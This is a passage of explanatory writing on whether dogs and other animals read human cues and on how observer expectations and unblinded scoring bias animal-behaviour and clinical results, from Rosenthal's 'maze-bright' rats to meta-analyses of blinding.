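Comparisons with wolves give some support to both domestication and learning. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* tested seven dogs and seven wolves at four months old with brief pointing from a distance. The dogs did better than chance and the wolves did not. Among adults, with eight animals of each kind, both did better than chance, with no detectable difference between them. Domestication may therefore have changed how early the skill appears rather than whether a wolf can acquire it. The groups were very small, however, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the adults.

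In *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012) tested 32 dogs and 20 chimpanzees. A person pointed at an object she wanted but could not reach, and the animal had to fetch it. The dogs succeeded and the chimpanzees did not. Chimpanzees are much more closely related to us than dogs are, so general similarity to humans does not explain the skill. But dogs usually have more practice at fetching things for people, so the result does not show how much of the skill comes from breeding and how much from upbringing.

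Upbringing seems to affect how well animals read human cues. *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs' understanding of human referential communication* cites several studies in its introduction in which shelter dogs did relatively badly. McKinley and Sambrook found that trained gundogs used pointing better than pets, which suggests learning, and that gundog breeds did better than other breeds, which suggests inheritance. Proops and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that horses need long experience to notice subtle signs of attention. But their young horses differed from the adults in age as well as experience, so some of the gap may reflect maturity. Proops and colleagues also cite a comparison of wild boar with domestic pigs in richer or poorer surroundings, in which experience predicted success better than domestication did.

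The pig study comes closest to the experiment that would separate the effects of breeding from those of learning. In that experiment, researchers would raise matched groups of dogs and wolves from birth, some with much human contact and some with little, and test them repeatedly from their first weeks. If domestication explains the ability to read human cues, young dogs should do better than young wolves at either level of contact, whereas if learning explains it, the amount of contact should matter more than the species. If dogs gain more than wolves from the same contact, breeding may have made them quicker to learn about people, and both explanations would be partly right.

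Separating association from communication requires a different test. *Do ostensive verbal signals have a unique importance when communicating with dogs?* used a task in which a reward is repeatedly hidden in one place and then in another. If calling the dog only makes it pay attention, it should find the reward in both places. If the dog takes the call as a sign that it is being taught where to look, it should keep searching the first place after the reward has moved. That error would be the evidence of social understanding, so a dog could not easily pass the test by following a hand.

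### Could responsiveness to people be a trait?

Hans was good at reading people, but that does not make his responsiveness a trait. A responsive animal would have to respond more than others of its kind to different people, to different signals and on different days. The sum used earlier for recorded scores treats cueing as a distortion to subtract. Here cueing is the quantity of interest:

responsiveness = behaviour with the signal − behaviour without it

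An animal's own baseline matters because a dog may reach the correct cup for reasons unrelated to the person. In ManyDogs 1, 78 per cent of the dogs noticeably favoured one side. A dog that always goes to the right chooses correctly about half the time, so we can't tell from its score how it responds to people.

The consortium also checked whether individual dogs performed consistently. A dog's success on odd-numbered trials was barely correlated with its success on even-numbered trials (0.07, which could easily be chance). The correlation between the two blocks was higher, at 0.26. The dogs' side preferences may explain the difference. If the food was on each side equally often, a dog that always went right and did well on odd trials must have done badly on even ones, which lowers the first correlation.

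Even the higher figure is too low for ranking individual dogs. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates how reliable a longer test would be:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between two blocks and *k* is the number of blocks. With *r* at 0.26, the two blocks together have a reliability of about 0.41. Reaching 0.8, a common target, would take about 11 blocks, or roughly 90 trials per dog, and a dog would probably learn the game or lose interest long before then. Both blocks took place in a single session, so the figure doesn't measure whether a dog would respond the same way a month later. A gesture that dogs follow more readily might reveal larger differences between dogs.

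Testing whether dogs read human cues consistently across situations requires evidence from outside the laboratory. *Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024) includes both the test results and owners' answers to a long questionnaire, which covers how often their dog immediately follows a pointing gesture with its gaze, so anyone can compare the two. A match would support consistency, although owners' answers are open to scoring bias.

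Differences between groups can also look like a trait. *Chronic State and Relationship to Humans Influence How Horses Decode Emotions* compared counts of horses' friendly behaviour towards an experimenter with their responses to emotional human voices. Across 23 horses, the friendlier ones held their ears forward for longer when they heard a happy voice, with a correlation of 0.43. But the horses came from two populations, one much friendlier than the other, and within the friendlier population friendliness did not predict responses to the voices. The overall correlation may partly reflect how the two groups lived, though the friendlier horses may also have been too alike for a correlation to show.

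If responsiveness turns out to be stable, it will affect the measurement of other traits. A handler's belief that a dog is timid will have more effect on a dog that watches people closely than on one that ignores them. Two equally bold dogs could therefore get different boldness scores only because one pays more attention to the handler.

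## Experiments that gave observers a false expectation

If a keeper calls an ape shy and then scores it as shy, the agreement is not evidence of bias, because the ape may really be shy. *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes the same problem in schools, where a teacher who expects a pupil to fail may be causing the failure or simply predicting it. Researchers can separate these possibilities by supplying the expectation themselves. They take animals that do not differ, randomly assign observers to hear different descriptions of them, and compare the results. If the gap is too large to be due to chance, the descriptions caused it, by changing either how observers treated the animals or how they scored them.

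### Rats with an invented pedigree

In Robert Rosenthal's early experiments on observer expectancy, student experimenters showed volunteers photographs of faces cut from a news magazine and asked them to rate each person from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). Rosenthal told some experimenters to expect an average of about +5 and others to expect −5, but all of them read out the same instructions. *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Rosenthal, 1963) reports three such experiments, with 30 experimenters and about 375 volunteers. In each one, every experimenter who expected high ratings got a higher average than every experimenter who expected low ones.

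In a later experiment, reported in *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* (1963), Rosenthal and Fode gave students five rats each, all of the same strain, and asked them to teach the rats to run a raised, T-shaped maze. They told half the students that their rats came from a line bred to be "maze-bright" and the other half that theirs came from a "maze-dull" line. Rosenthal later wrote that there were 12 students, six for each label, but the original paper reports 65 rats in 13 groups, one group more than 12 students would need.

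The supposedly bright rats did better from the start. The "dull" rats made poor progress and sometimes would not leave the starting position. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2018), the "bright" rats did almost twice as well.

Rosenthal and Reed Lawson then ran a similar experiment at Ohio State University, published in 1964. This time the rats learned in Skinner boxes, where an animal gets a reward for an action such as pressing a lever. The rats labelled bright again learned better. Rosenthal puts the probability of getting gaps like these by chance at 1 in 100 for one experiment and 1 in 50 for the other. The two experiments together had 50 students and 80 rats, so the Skinner-box experiment must have had about 38 students and no more than 20 rats, with several students sharing each rat.

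One of the experiments lasted a whole academic quarter, and at the end the researchers told the students about the deception. The students who had worked with "dull" rats all admired how cleverly the researchers had fooled the other students, but said that their own rat was "obviously really dull". They may have been right, because months of their handling could have made the rat a poor performer.

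### Handling, misrecording or both

Random labelling shows that the labels caused the difference, but not how. Rosenthal believed the students had changed the rats' behaviour. In a questionnaire after the maze experiment, students with "bright" rats described them as brighter, more pleasant and more likeable. They also reported being friendlier and more enthusiastic with their rats, talking to them less, and handling them more often and more gently. Rosenthal told New Hampshire Public Radio that gentle handling can by itself improve a rat's performance.

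The questionnaire is weaker evidence than it seems, because the students answered it after seeing how their rats had done. A student whose rat learned quickly had good reason to like it, and may have remembered being kind to it. The rats that refused to leave the start are better evidence of a real change in behaviour, because a student is unlikely to mistake a stationary rat for a running one.

Misrecording also played some part in Rosenthal's experiments. Rosenthal checked his experimenters' records and sums and found few errors, but the errors were not always random. The experimenters who showed the most bias tended to make more and larger mistakes, in the direction of their hypothesis. He based his own calculations on the raw data, which removed any errors in the students' arithmetic but would not have corrected for a student who was too generous in judging whether a rat had taken the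 correct turn.

A few students who believed that their rats were dull cheated by prodding them along or handing in invented data. Rosenthal argues that cheating could not have produced the gap between "bright" and "dull" rats, because the cheating he knew about mostly made it smaller. The students wanted their rats to learn so that they could finish the experiment and start the next one, which gave those with "dull" rats the strongest reason to help them. But he could only judge the cheating that he discovered. A student who added a few successes to a "bright" rat's record would have produced the data that everyone expected, so nobody would have had a reason to check it. Rosenthal later wrote that neither rat experiment showed any evidence of falsified results, which is hard to reconcile with his 1963 account.

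Filming the runs would have largely separated the two effects. If a coder who did not know the labels had scored the films, a gap between the groups in that coder's scores would have measured the effect of handling, and any further gap in the students' own scores would have measured scoring bias. Without such films, we can only say that both probably contributed and that handling probably mattered more, because it is the simplest explanation for the rats that would not move and Rosenthal found few errors.

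### The dispute over Rosenthal's results

Some studies did not find the effect. Rosenthal mentions a master's thesis by Ursula Ekren, in which eight experimenters gave an intelligence test to 32 people and the experimenters' expectations made no difference. He doubted whether they had noticed the expectations she tried to give them. Another thesis, *The role of the experimenter in a concept learning task*, also reported no effect, though its eight experimenters believed that some of their 64 subjects were bright and others dull. Working with rats, Ingraham and Harrington proposed in 1966 that experience makes an experimenter less prone to bias, but a later re-analysis interpreted their data somewhat differently.

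The main criticism came from Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver, who argued in 1968 that most of the published experiments had not clearly demonstrated an effect of the experimenter's expectations. Where the results did match the expectation, they said Rosenthal had not ruled out misjudged, misrecorded or invented data. In a reply that year, whose title referred to "the reassuring nature of the null hypothesis decision procedure", Rosenthal objected to sorting experiments into successes and failures by whether they passed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

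The small size of the maze experiment gives some support to both Rosenthal and his critics. Rosenthal assigned the labels to students, and the five rats that one student trained were not independent of each other, so the fair comparison is between six students and six others. If the label really shifts students' results by 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large effect, an experiment of this size would reach significance only about one time in four. The other three attempts would look like failed replications even though the effect was real, which supports Rosenthal. But the experiment could reach significance only if the measured gap was about 1.3 standard deviations or more. If journals mainly accept significant results, published experiments of this size will therefore exaggerate the effect, which supports his critics.

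In 1978 Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin reviewed 345 experiments on expectancy effects, most of them with human subjects. They measured each effect using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation.

| Research area | Share of results significant in the expected direction | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory interviews | 38% | 0.14 |
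| Reaction time | 22% | 0.17 |
| Learning and ability | 29% | 0.54 |
| Judging people | 27% | 0.55 |
| Inkblot tests | 44% | 0.84 |
| Everyday situations | 40% | 0.88 |
| Judging physical stimuli | 43% | 1.05 |
| Animal learning | 73% | 1.73 |

If expectations did nothing, about 5 per cent of results would be significant in the expected direction by chance. Researchers might have left unsuccessful experiments unpublished, so Rosenthal and Rubin calculated that it would take more than 65,000 missing experiments to bring the combined result back to the edge of significance. This is good evidence that expectations have an effect in at least some of these experiments, but it does not show how large the effect is or whether it is real in every area. The calculation assumes that the missing experiments would average zero effect. Fewer would be needed if researchers had been more likely to hide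 results opposite to the expected direction.

Animal learning has by far the largest effect, with a *d* of 1.73. At that size, a rat picked at random from the "bright" group would beat one picked at random from the "dull" group nearly nine times in ten. The true effect is probably smaller. Across all areas, doctoral dissertations, which are less likely to go unreported when the results are unremarkable, had a median *d* of 0.38, compared with 0.82 for the other studies. Experiments with special controls against cheating and recording errors had a median of 0.48, while the median of the eight areas was 0.70. Cheating and misrecording may therefore explain part of the effect, but the controlled experiments could have differed from the rest in many other ways.

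Labels probably have some effect on animals in learning experiments, though its size is uncertain. An effect appeared in both of Rosenthal's rat experiments, and later researchers found signs of one in other species when observers weren't allowed to touch the animals.

### One animal, two stories

In the 1960s, psychologists argued about whether flatworms could learn. Their evidence was often the number of times a worm turned its head or contracted its body when a light came on. Rosenthal and Halas had already reported that different experimenters got reliably different results from flatworms. In 1963 Cordaro and Ison told some observers to expect many turns and contractions and others to expect few, and the observers who expected more reported more. A worm is much less likely than a rat to respond to a student's mood, so this result points more towards scoring bias.

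Tuyttens and colleagues had veterinary students score the same video recordings under true and false descriptions, so differences in the animals' behaviour could not explain differences in the scores. One of their three tests used the panting cattle described earlier. In another, students scored a higher ratio of friendly to hostile interactions among pigs when they believed that breeders had selected the pigs for their good influence on pen-mates. In the third, students saw more positive emotions and fewer negative ones in hens when they believed that the hens came from an organic farm.

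David Marsh and Teresa Hanlon's 2004 experiment tested students who watched red-backed salamanders, and Keaney and colleagues list it among those that demonstrated observer bias in undergraduates. Keaney and colleagues ran their own experiment, a rare recent example of the method, with pigeons in classes between 2021 and 2023. One email told students that the pigeons had just come through winter, when about 30 per cent of them die, and the other suggested that the birds were overfed.

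| Animals | Stories compared | What observers did | Effect of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live rats | Bred to learn well or badly | Trained and scored them | "Bright" rats learned better |
| Flatworms | Many or few movements to come | Counted turns and contractions | Higher counts when expecting many |
| Pigs on video | Bred for good influence on pen-mates, or not | Scored friendly and hostile interactions | More friendly relative to hostile |
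| Cattle on video | Air 5 °C warmer than it was, or the true temperature | Rated panting | Higher ratings for warmer air |
| Hens on video | Organic or conventional farm | Rated emotional state | Happier "organic" hens |
| Pigeons on video | Near starvation or overfed | Estimated the share of birds feeding | None detected |
| Pigeons on video | Near starvation or overfed | Counted pecks by two birds | None detected between the randomly assigned groups |

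The pigeon emails could only have had a weak effect, because many students ended up expecting the opposite of what their email implied. If about 30 per cent of each group did so, and believing the birds were hungry added 4.1 pecks a minute to a student's count, the two groups should have differed by only about 1.7 pecks a minute. Keaney and colleagues measured a difference of 1.6. The margin of uncertainty ran from 2.0 pecks in the opposite direction to 5.4 in the expected one, so the emails may have had no effect on the counts.

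### Impressions and counts

Expectations seem likely to distort a general impression more than a count. The hens test used qualitative behaviour assessment, in which an observer rates an animal's overall demeanour with words such as "tense", "anxious" or "relaxed". Fleming, Wickham and colleagues (2015) studied how such ratings change with the visual or verbal information observers receive. They regard sensitivity to context as one of the method's strengths, but also as a source of bias if researchers do not manage it properly.

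Context can help an observer understand what an animal is doing. A cow standing still in the shade may be resting or ill, and knowing that a vet has just treated it would reasonably affect how we describe it. But the students watched the same hens under both labels, so the word "organic" gave them no new information about the birds' behaviour. Such a label is especially misleading in a comparison of farms. If assessors rate hens as happier because the farm is organic, and researchers then use those ratings to test whether organic hens are happier, they are treating the assessors' expectation as evidence that it is correct.

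Labels can shape impressions of character in the same way. In 1964 Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school in South San Francisco that a new test had identified about a fifth of their pupils as likely to make unusual intellectual gains that year. The researchers had picked the names at random. At the end of the year, teachers described these pupils as happier, more curious and more interesting than the others, and tended to see them as more affectionate and better adjusted. Among the other children, those who gained most in IQ got less favourable descriptions. Rosenthal and Jacobson acknowledge that the chosen children may have become livelier or may only have seemed so to their teachers. Because the teachers had both taught and rated the children, this experiment has the same ambiguity as the one with the rats.

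Counting doesn't always prevent observer bias. Keaney and colleagues had expected students' estimates of the percentage of pigeons feeding to be more open to bias than their peck counts, because the students had only a minute to judge a flock of about 200 birds. But students who had said they expected hungry birds gave estimates only about 5 percentage points higher than the other students did, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two groups' peck counts differed by more than a third.

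The difference probably came from how the students chose birds, not from how they counted pecks. Only 10 per cent of their observations were of birds that never fed, compared with 34 per cent of a random sample from the same video. Students who expected hungry pigeons may have been even more drawn to busy birds, so their results could have been biased even if they counted every peck correctly. Keaney's team recommend using a grid and random numbers to assign each student a bird, which would test the counting by itself.

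The large review suggests a similar lesson. Expectancy effects were among the smallest for reaction times, which usually come from a clock, and among the largest for judgements of inkblots and physical stimuli. But these areas differ in other ways too, and the effect was even smaller for laboratory interviews, which leave plenty of room for interpretation. The effect was largest for animal learning, even though it is fairly easy to see whether a rat turned left or right. If that effect is real, it probably came more from how experimenters treated the animals than from how they scored them.

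### How strongly the observer believes the story

Holman and colleagues say that bias is strongest when researchers expect a particular result, measure something subjective and have an incentive to confirm their prediction. Of these conditions, the experiments with planted beliefs best support the first. In the hen test, the size of the bias was related to the students' existing opinions about the welfare of organic and conventional hens. The label worked by calling up those opinions. The pigeon emails contained a claim about birds that the students had no reason to care about, and many of them apparently did not take it in.

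A false story influences people less when they already know the subject. Stephen Raudenbush analysed 18 experiments like the school one and found that the prediction had almost no effect when teachers had already known their pupils for about two weeks. Robert Thorndike, an expert on testing, pointed out that the original experiment's test gave one ordinary class an average reasoning score in the range of intellectual disability, which casts doubt on all the gains it measured. Raudenbush's result still matters for animal research. An owner who has lived with a dog for years would probably ignore a stranger's claim that it is bold, so researchers could not use a planted story to measure how much the owner's existing opinion biases the scores.

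Observers can also form an expectation during the study. Rosenthal gave 12 experimenters six people each to test with the photographs. The first two people were accomplices, who gave some experimenters the ratings they expected and gave others unexpected ratings. The other four knew nothing about the experiment, but their ratings were closer to the experimenter's expectations when the accomplices had given the expected ratings than when they had not. Rosenthal suggests that early results change experimenters' expectations and mood. A chance run of bold behaviour in a dog's first sessions could affect its handler in the same way, so that later sessions appear to confirm that the dog is bold.

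Rosenthal compared the results experimenters said they expected with the data they later obtained. Among 36 experimenters who received little or no pay and no instruction to bias their results, the median correlation was 0.43. Among 30 who had a bigger incentive, or more explicit instructions to bias the results, the correlation was −0.21, so their data leaned slightly against their expectations. He thought that people who feel bribed may resist, out of independence or scientific integrity.

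Almost all the observers were students, so the experiments may not apply to working scientists. Tuyttens and colleagues warn that veterinary students may not be representative of professional animal behaviour researchers, who have more practice at telling similar behaviours apart. Keaney and colleagues reply that their classroom results probably understate the problem, because students have nothing to gain from a particular result, whereas researchers need positive findings for publications and funding. Rosenthal's reversal is only weak evidence against this argument, because scientists who hope that a theory is right rarely experience that hope as a bribe, and so have less reason to resist it. Still, nobody can infer the size of a professional's bias from a student's. To measure it, researchers would have to give experienced observers recordings of the species they study, with false labels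 that fit the theories they hold.

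## How much larger unblinded results are

To learn how much scientists' expectations distort published results, researchers have compared findings recorded blind with findings recorded by people who knew which group each subject was in. They have done this in three ways.

| What they compare | What stays the same | What else could cause a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A blind and an unblinded coder scoring the same subjects | The subjects, their treatment and the rest of the study | Differences between the coders in training, timing or method |
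| Similar studies, some blind and some not | The topic and the general method | Differences in sample size, care or resources |
| Thousands of papers, sorted by computer according to whether they contain the word "blind" | Very little | Anything that tends to go with the word, including the field and the journal |

When a blinded and an unblinded coder score the same subjects, a gap between their scores is the best evidence that knowing the groups caused it. But the gap can only reveal scoring bias, because any cueing has already changed the behaviour that both coders see. Comparisons between whole studies can also pick up cueing, but they mix its effect with those of every other difference between the studies.

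### Two assessors for the same patients

Most comparisons of two coders come from medicine, where coders are usually called assessors. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) collected 21 trials in which a blind and an unblinded assessor judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Both kinds of assessor judged nearly all of the 4,391 patients.

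For each trial, the team calculated one odds ratio from the unblinded assessments and another from the blind ones. An odds ratio here is the odds of a bad outcome in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a figure below 1 favours the treatment. They then divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blind one. The average result was 0.64, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. Knowing who had received the treatment therefore lowered the odds ratio by about 36 per cent on average, which made the treatment look better.

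The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than the blind assessors in both groups, 18 per cent fewer among control patients and 35 per cent fewer among treated patients. The leniency common to both groups largely cancels when the groups are compared, and the bias comes from the extra leniency towards treated patients.

Scoring very few patients differently can produce a bias of this size. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and a blind assessor records 20 failures among the treated patients and 30 among the controls, which gives an odds ratio of 0.58. If an unblinded assessor counts six of the treated failures as successes, the odds ratio falls to 0.38, which is 35 per cent lower, although the two assessors agree about 194 of the 200 patients. In the real trials, changing the scores of about 3 per cent of patients was typically enough to remove the bias.

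The bias varied a great deal between trials. Unblinded assessors were more optimistic about the treatment in 15 of the 21. Hróbjartsson's team advise against using the average of 36 per cent as a correction factor, because neither the direction nor the size of the bias can be predicted in a single trial.

The same group found that observer bias reversed direction in some trials that measure how long it takes for something to happen, such as a disease getting worse. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) reports that in seven trials of a new treatment against a standard control, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by about 27 per cent. In four other trials, which compared a drug for an eye infection taken by mouth with the same drug given by drip, unblinded assessors favoured the drip, which was the control.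 They may have expected a drip to work better than a pill.

Across all 11 trials, the ratio was 0.88 (interval 0.69 to 1.12), so the combined result is compatible with no bias. The researchers think this average masks two opposite biases. That is plausible, but it depends on separating the four trials from the rest, and the reversed result was only borderline.

Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, report that unblinded assessors exaggerated effects on rating-scale outcomes by 0.23 standard deviations, again in trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. Trait scores in animals are more like these ratings than like a yes-or-no outcome such as whether a wound has healed.

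Even this design has weaknesses. In some trials the two assessors saw the patient at different times, or one examined a wound while the other looked at a photograph. Each of the 21 trials in the 2012 review had at least one of five problems that the team had listed beforehand, although the problems did not clearly affect the results. The design also cannot detect any bias introduced by unblinded doctors who treated one group more attentively.

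Randomising the blinding would catch both kinds of distortion, and some medical trials have done this by randomly assigning patients to sub-studies in which they either know their treatment or do not. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a 2021 review, says that patients who knew their treatment reported benefits 0.56 standard deviations larger than patients who did not. However, patients who report their own symptoms are both subject and coder, so this figure combines real changes in how they felt with changes in how they described it. An equivalent animal study would randomly assign handlers to know or not know which group each animal is in.

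### Ants that should not fight their nestmates

*Reporting animal research*, which explains the ARRIVE guidelines for describing animal experiments, notes that direct comparisons of this kind are scarce for animals, so researchers have mostly had to compare one study with another. Ants were well suited to this because many laboratories had run much the same test on them.

Ants attack intruders from other colonies but usually tolerate their own nestmates. To study how they tell the difference, researchers put ants together and record any aggression, often using a pair of nestmates, which they expect to get along, as the control. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar (2013), in *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, found 79 such experiments. In 23 of them (29 per cent), the paper stated that the observers did not know which colonies the ants came from.

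| | Blind observers | Other observers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that reported aggression between nestmates | 11 of 15 (73%) | 9 of 42 (21%) |
| Average difference in aggression between nestmates and strangers, in standard deviations | 1.38 | 2.76 |

The two rows cover overlapping but not identical sets of experiments, because some papers did not give enough information for both calculations. Observers who knew they were watching nestmates were much less likely to report a fight than blinded observers were, and the gap between nestmates and strangers was twice as large in unblinded studies. Both differences were statistically significant.

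Ants are small and quick, so an observer who expects no aggression could easily miss a brief bite to the leg. Some signals are also ambiguous. An ant may open its mandibles to threaten another ant or to ask it for food, and an observer who knows which colonies the ants come from can choose one interpretation without noticing the ambiguity.

Because of that ambiguity, the real difference may be larger than the blind figure of 1.38. Blind observers will mistake some nestmates' begging for a threat, which shrinks the measured difference between nestmates and strangers. This doesn't justify telling observers which ants are nestmates, since the experiment is supposed to find out whether nestmates behave differently.

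A more serious weakness is that the blind and unblinded experiments used different species and tests, and van Wilgenburg and Elgar did not match them. They also counted a study as unblinded if the paper did not mention blinding. They calculate that seven wrongly classified studies would be enough to make the first difference non-significant, but think so many errors are unlikely. Nobody can check this from the papers alone, because a team may have worked blind without reporting it.

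### Eighty-three matched pairs

Holman and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison by pairing blind studies in evolutionary biology with similar experiments that were not done blind. They found 93 pairs but excluded 10 because at least one paper in each gave too little data, which left 83.

They measured each result with Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples:

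*g* = (difference between the averages ÷ pooled standard deviation) × (1 − 3 ÷ (4*N* − 9))

where *N* is the total number of subjects. In the shelter example, the spray appeared to add 0.8 points and the standard deviation was 2, which gives 0.40. With 40 dogs the correction is about 0.98, so *g* is 0.39. Because *g* has no units, it allows a comparison between a study of birdsong and a study of beetle size.

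Holman's team expected unblinded studies to have larger effects, so they extracted the effect sizes without knowing which studies were blind. They also had volunteers guess from the abstracts which paper in a pair had the larger effect, since being able to tell might have influenced the team's choice of pairs. The guesses had no detectable relation to the correct answers.

The unblinded study had the larger effect in 53 of the 83 pairs, or nearly 64 per cent, compared with the half expected by chance. Its effect was larger by 0.55 on average, but a few extreme results affect that figure, including two studies with effects of 9.1 and 18.0. The median difference was 0.38. A meta-analysis, which gives more weight to precise studies, estimated the effect of blindness at −0.29, with an interval from −0.55 to −0.025, which narrowly excludes zero.

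The 27 per cent comes from this meta-analysis. The average effect across the papers was 1.17, and the model adds 0.19 for the number of authors on a paper, because papers with more authors tended to report larger effects. The sum is then

unblinded: 1.17 + 0.19 = 1.36

blind: 1.36 − 0.29 = 1.07

1.36 ÷ 1.07 = 1.27

so the unblinded effect is 27 per cent larger. The figure looks more exact than it is. The adjustment for authors was not statistically significant, and without it the answer is 33 per cent. If we keep 1.36 and put in the two ends of the interval for blindness, the exaggeration could be anything from 2 to 68 per cent.

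The percentage also depends on the size of the effect being exaggerated. In the medical trials with rating scales, the bias of 0.23 standard deviations was smaller than Holman's 0.29, yet Holman and colleagues list it as a 68 per cent exaggeration because the blind assessors in those trials had found an effect of only about 0.34. If bias adds a fixed amount, an unblinded behavioural study of a true difference of 0.3 would report about 0.6, an exaggeration of nearly 100 per cent. Holman and colleagues note that 0.29 is at least as large as the effects that evolutionary biologists typically study. However, their model assumes a fixed amount, and there are too few pairs to show whether the bias instead grows with the effect.

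### A search through 870,000 papers

Holman and colleagues also searched by computer for signs of bias across the life sciences. They began with 870,962 open-access papers, kept those that seemed to describe experiments, and extracted the *p*-values. They classed a paper as blind if it contained the word "blind", "blinded" or "blindly". A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

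Their two analyses gave different results. The first used 55,688 *p*-values that authors had reported exactly, as in "*p* = 0.03", from 7,644 papers. It found no detectable difference between blind and unblinded papers. The second covered 12,710 papers and compared the share of each paper's *p*-values that fell below 0.05. This share was higher in the unblinded papers, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

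The comparison of exact *p*-values may have missed a difference because it had fewer values, or because it left out the many results that papers report only as "*p* < 0.001" or "not significant". Holman and colleagues also suggest that unblinded researchers may find it easier to push a result across the significance threshold, which would change the share of significant results more than the average *p*-value.

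The size of the second result is doubtful. In the model for the share of significant results, blindness has a coefficient of −0.12. Holman and colleagues interpret this as a drop of 12 percentage points. Since the average paper had 9.9 *p*-values, they conclude that each unblinded paper contains about 1.2 extra significant results.

But the model has binomial errors, and such models normally use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The model's starting value of 1.29 cannot be a proportion because it is above 1, but as log-odds it corresponds to 78.4 per cent of *p*-values being significant. Subtracting 0.12 gives 1.17, or 76.3 per cent, a difference of about 2 percentage points.

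It could be closer to 3 points, because Holman and colleagues say that they rescaled the variables before fitting the model. If they rescaled blindness too, the step from an unblinded paper to a blind one is about 0.18, not 0.12. On either reading, unblinded papers would have one extra significant result for every three to five papers, far fewer than the 1.2 extra results per paper that the article still gives. The team put their data and analysis scripts online as *Data from: Prolific observer bias in the life sciences* (2015), so anyone can check which reading is right by rerunning the model. The probable error doesn't affect the direction of the result or the 27 per cent, which came from the matched pairs.

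A word search is an imprecise way to identify unblinded studies. A paper may lack the word "blind" because blinding was unnecessary, for example if a machine took the measurements. Such papers dilute the comparison, so Holman and colleagues think that their search probably underestimates the effect.

### Are blind studies better in other ways?

Researchers who work blind may also plan larger samples, assign subjects more carefully and report their failures more honestly. Any of these habits could make their reported effects smaller, even if blinding itself made no difference.

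Holman's pairs show some sign of this. The blind studies averaged about 66 subjects and the unblinded ones about 39, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Journals' preference for significant results could by itself have exaggerated the effects in the smaller, unblinded studies, as it may have done in Rosenthal's maze experiment. If the samples are totals split evenly between two groups, a study of 39 subjects needs a measured *g* of about 0.65 to reach significance, while a study of 66 needs only about 0.49. The average effect in Holman's sample was 1.17, well above both thresholds, so this preference probably explains only part of the gap between blind and unblinded results.

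Medical researchers have enough trials to examine the problem more closely. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies that had compared blinded and unblinded trials. For assessors judging yes-or-no outcomes, they found these ratios, where a figure below 1 again means that the unblinded results flattered the treatment:

| Comparison | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
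|---|---|---|
| Blind and unblinded assessors within the same trial | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Blind trials against unblinded trials | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| The same, adjusted for other features of the trials | 397 | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |

After adjustment, the gap between blind and unblinded trials disappears. Pitre and colleagues mainly wanted studies to adjust for allocation concealment, which means that the person enrolling a patient cannot tell which group the patient will join. But the adjusted figure comes from a single study, and its interval is wide enough to include an exaggeration of 12 per cent. This result is a good reason to distrust the size of any gap between whole studies, but it cannot explain the gap in the first row, where the two assessors judged patients in the same trial.

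The MetaBLIND study of 2020, one of the largest of its kind, also found no evidence that blinded and unblinded trials give different results. Pitre and colleagues say that its estimates were too imprecise to rule out bias in either direction. The type of outcome may matter too. When Page and colleagues combined four studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, the ratio for unblinded assessors was 1.01, which is almost no effect. The exaggerations appeared when the outcomes were subjective. This fits scoring bias, since assessors' hopes have little influence on whether a death is recorded. However, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no significant link between subjectivity and bias within their own 21 trials.

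Results from laboratory animals are also mixed. *Reporting animal research* states that a lack of randomisation and blinding can inflate effects by 30 to 45 per cent, but this figure does not separate the effect of blinding from that of randomisation. Holman and colleagues cite three reviews in which blinding made no significant difference, two of them on experimental treatments for stroke.

Pitre and colleagues suggest that selection could also make the measured gap too small. Researchers are more likely to insist on blinding when they know that an outcome is easy to misjudge, so the blind studies may include the hardest measurements, where some bias is likely to remain.

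There is a strong case that unblinded scoring distorts results in studies of animal behaviour, but the 27 per cent figure is a rough estimate that could be much too high or too low. The ant studies suggest a much larger distortion for fast, ambiguous behaviour, but that comparison was less carefully matched than the one behind the 27 per cent figure. I would not apply either number to a study of boldness in dogs.

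### How often researchers work blind

Blind studies of animal behaviour are rare. Burghardt and colleagues, whose survey Holman and colleagues cite, examined 960 empirical studies from five animal behaviour journals and found that 6.3 per cent were blind. Papers from psychology departments or journals were blind more often than those from biology, which suggests that training and the habits of a field strongly influence whether researchers use blinding.

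Other counts are higher, partly because they cover different kinds of work:

| Sample | Share reported as blind |
|---|---|
| 960 studies in five animal behaviour journals | 6.3% |
| 12,710 life-science papers in Holman's text search | 13.4% |
| 2,220 medical experiments on animals (data collector blind) | 24% |
| 33 studies of kin recognition in the journal *Animal Behaviour*, 1987 to 1989 | 27% |
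| 79 experiments on nestmate recognition in ants, found by 2011 | 29% |

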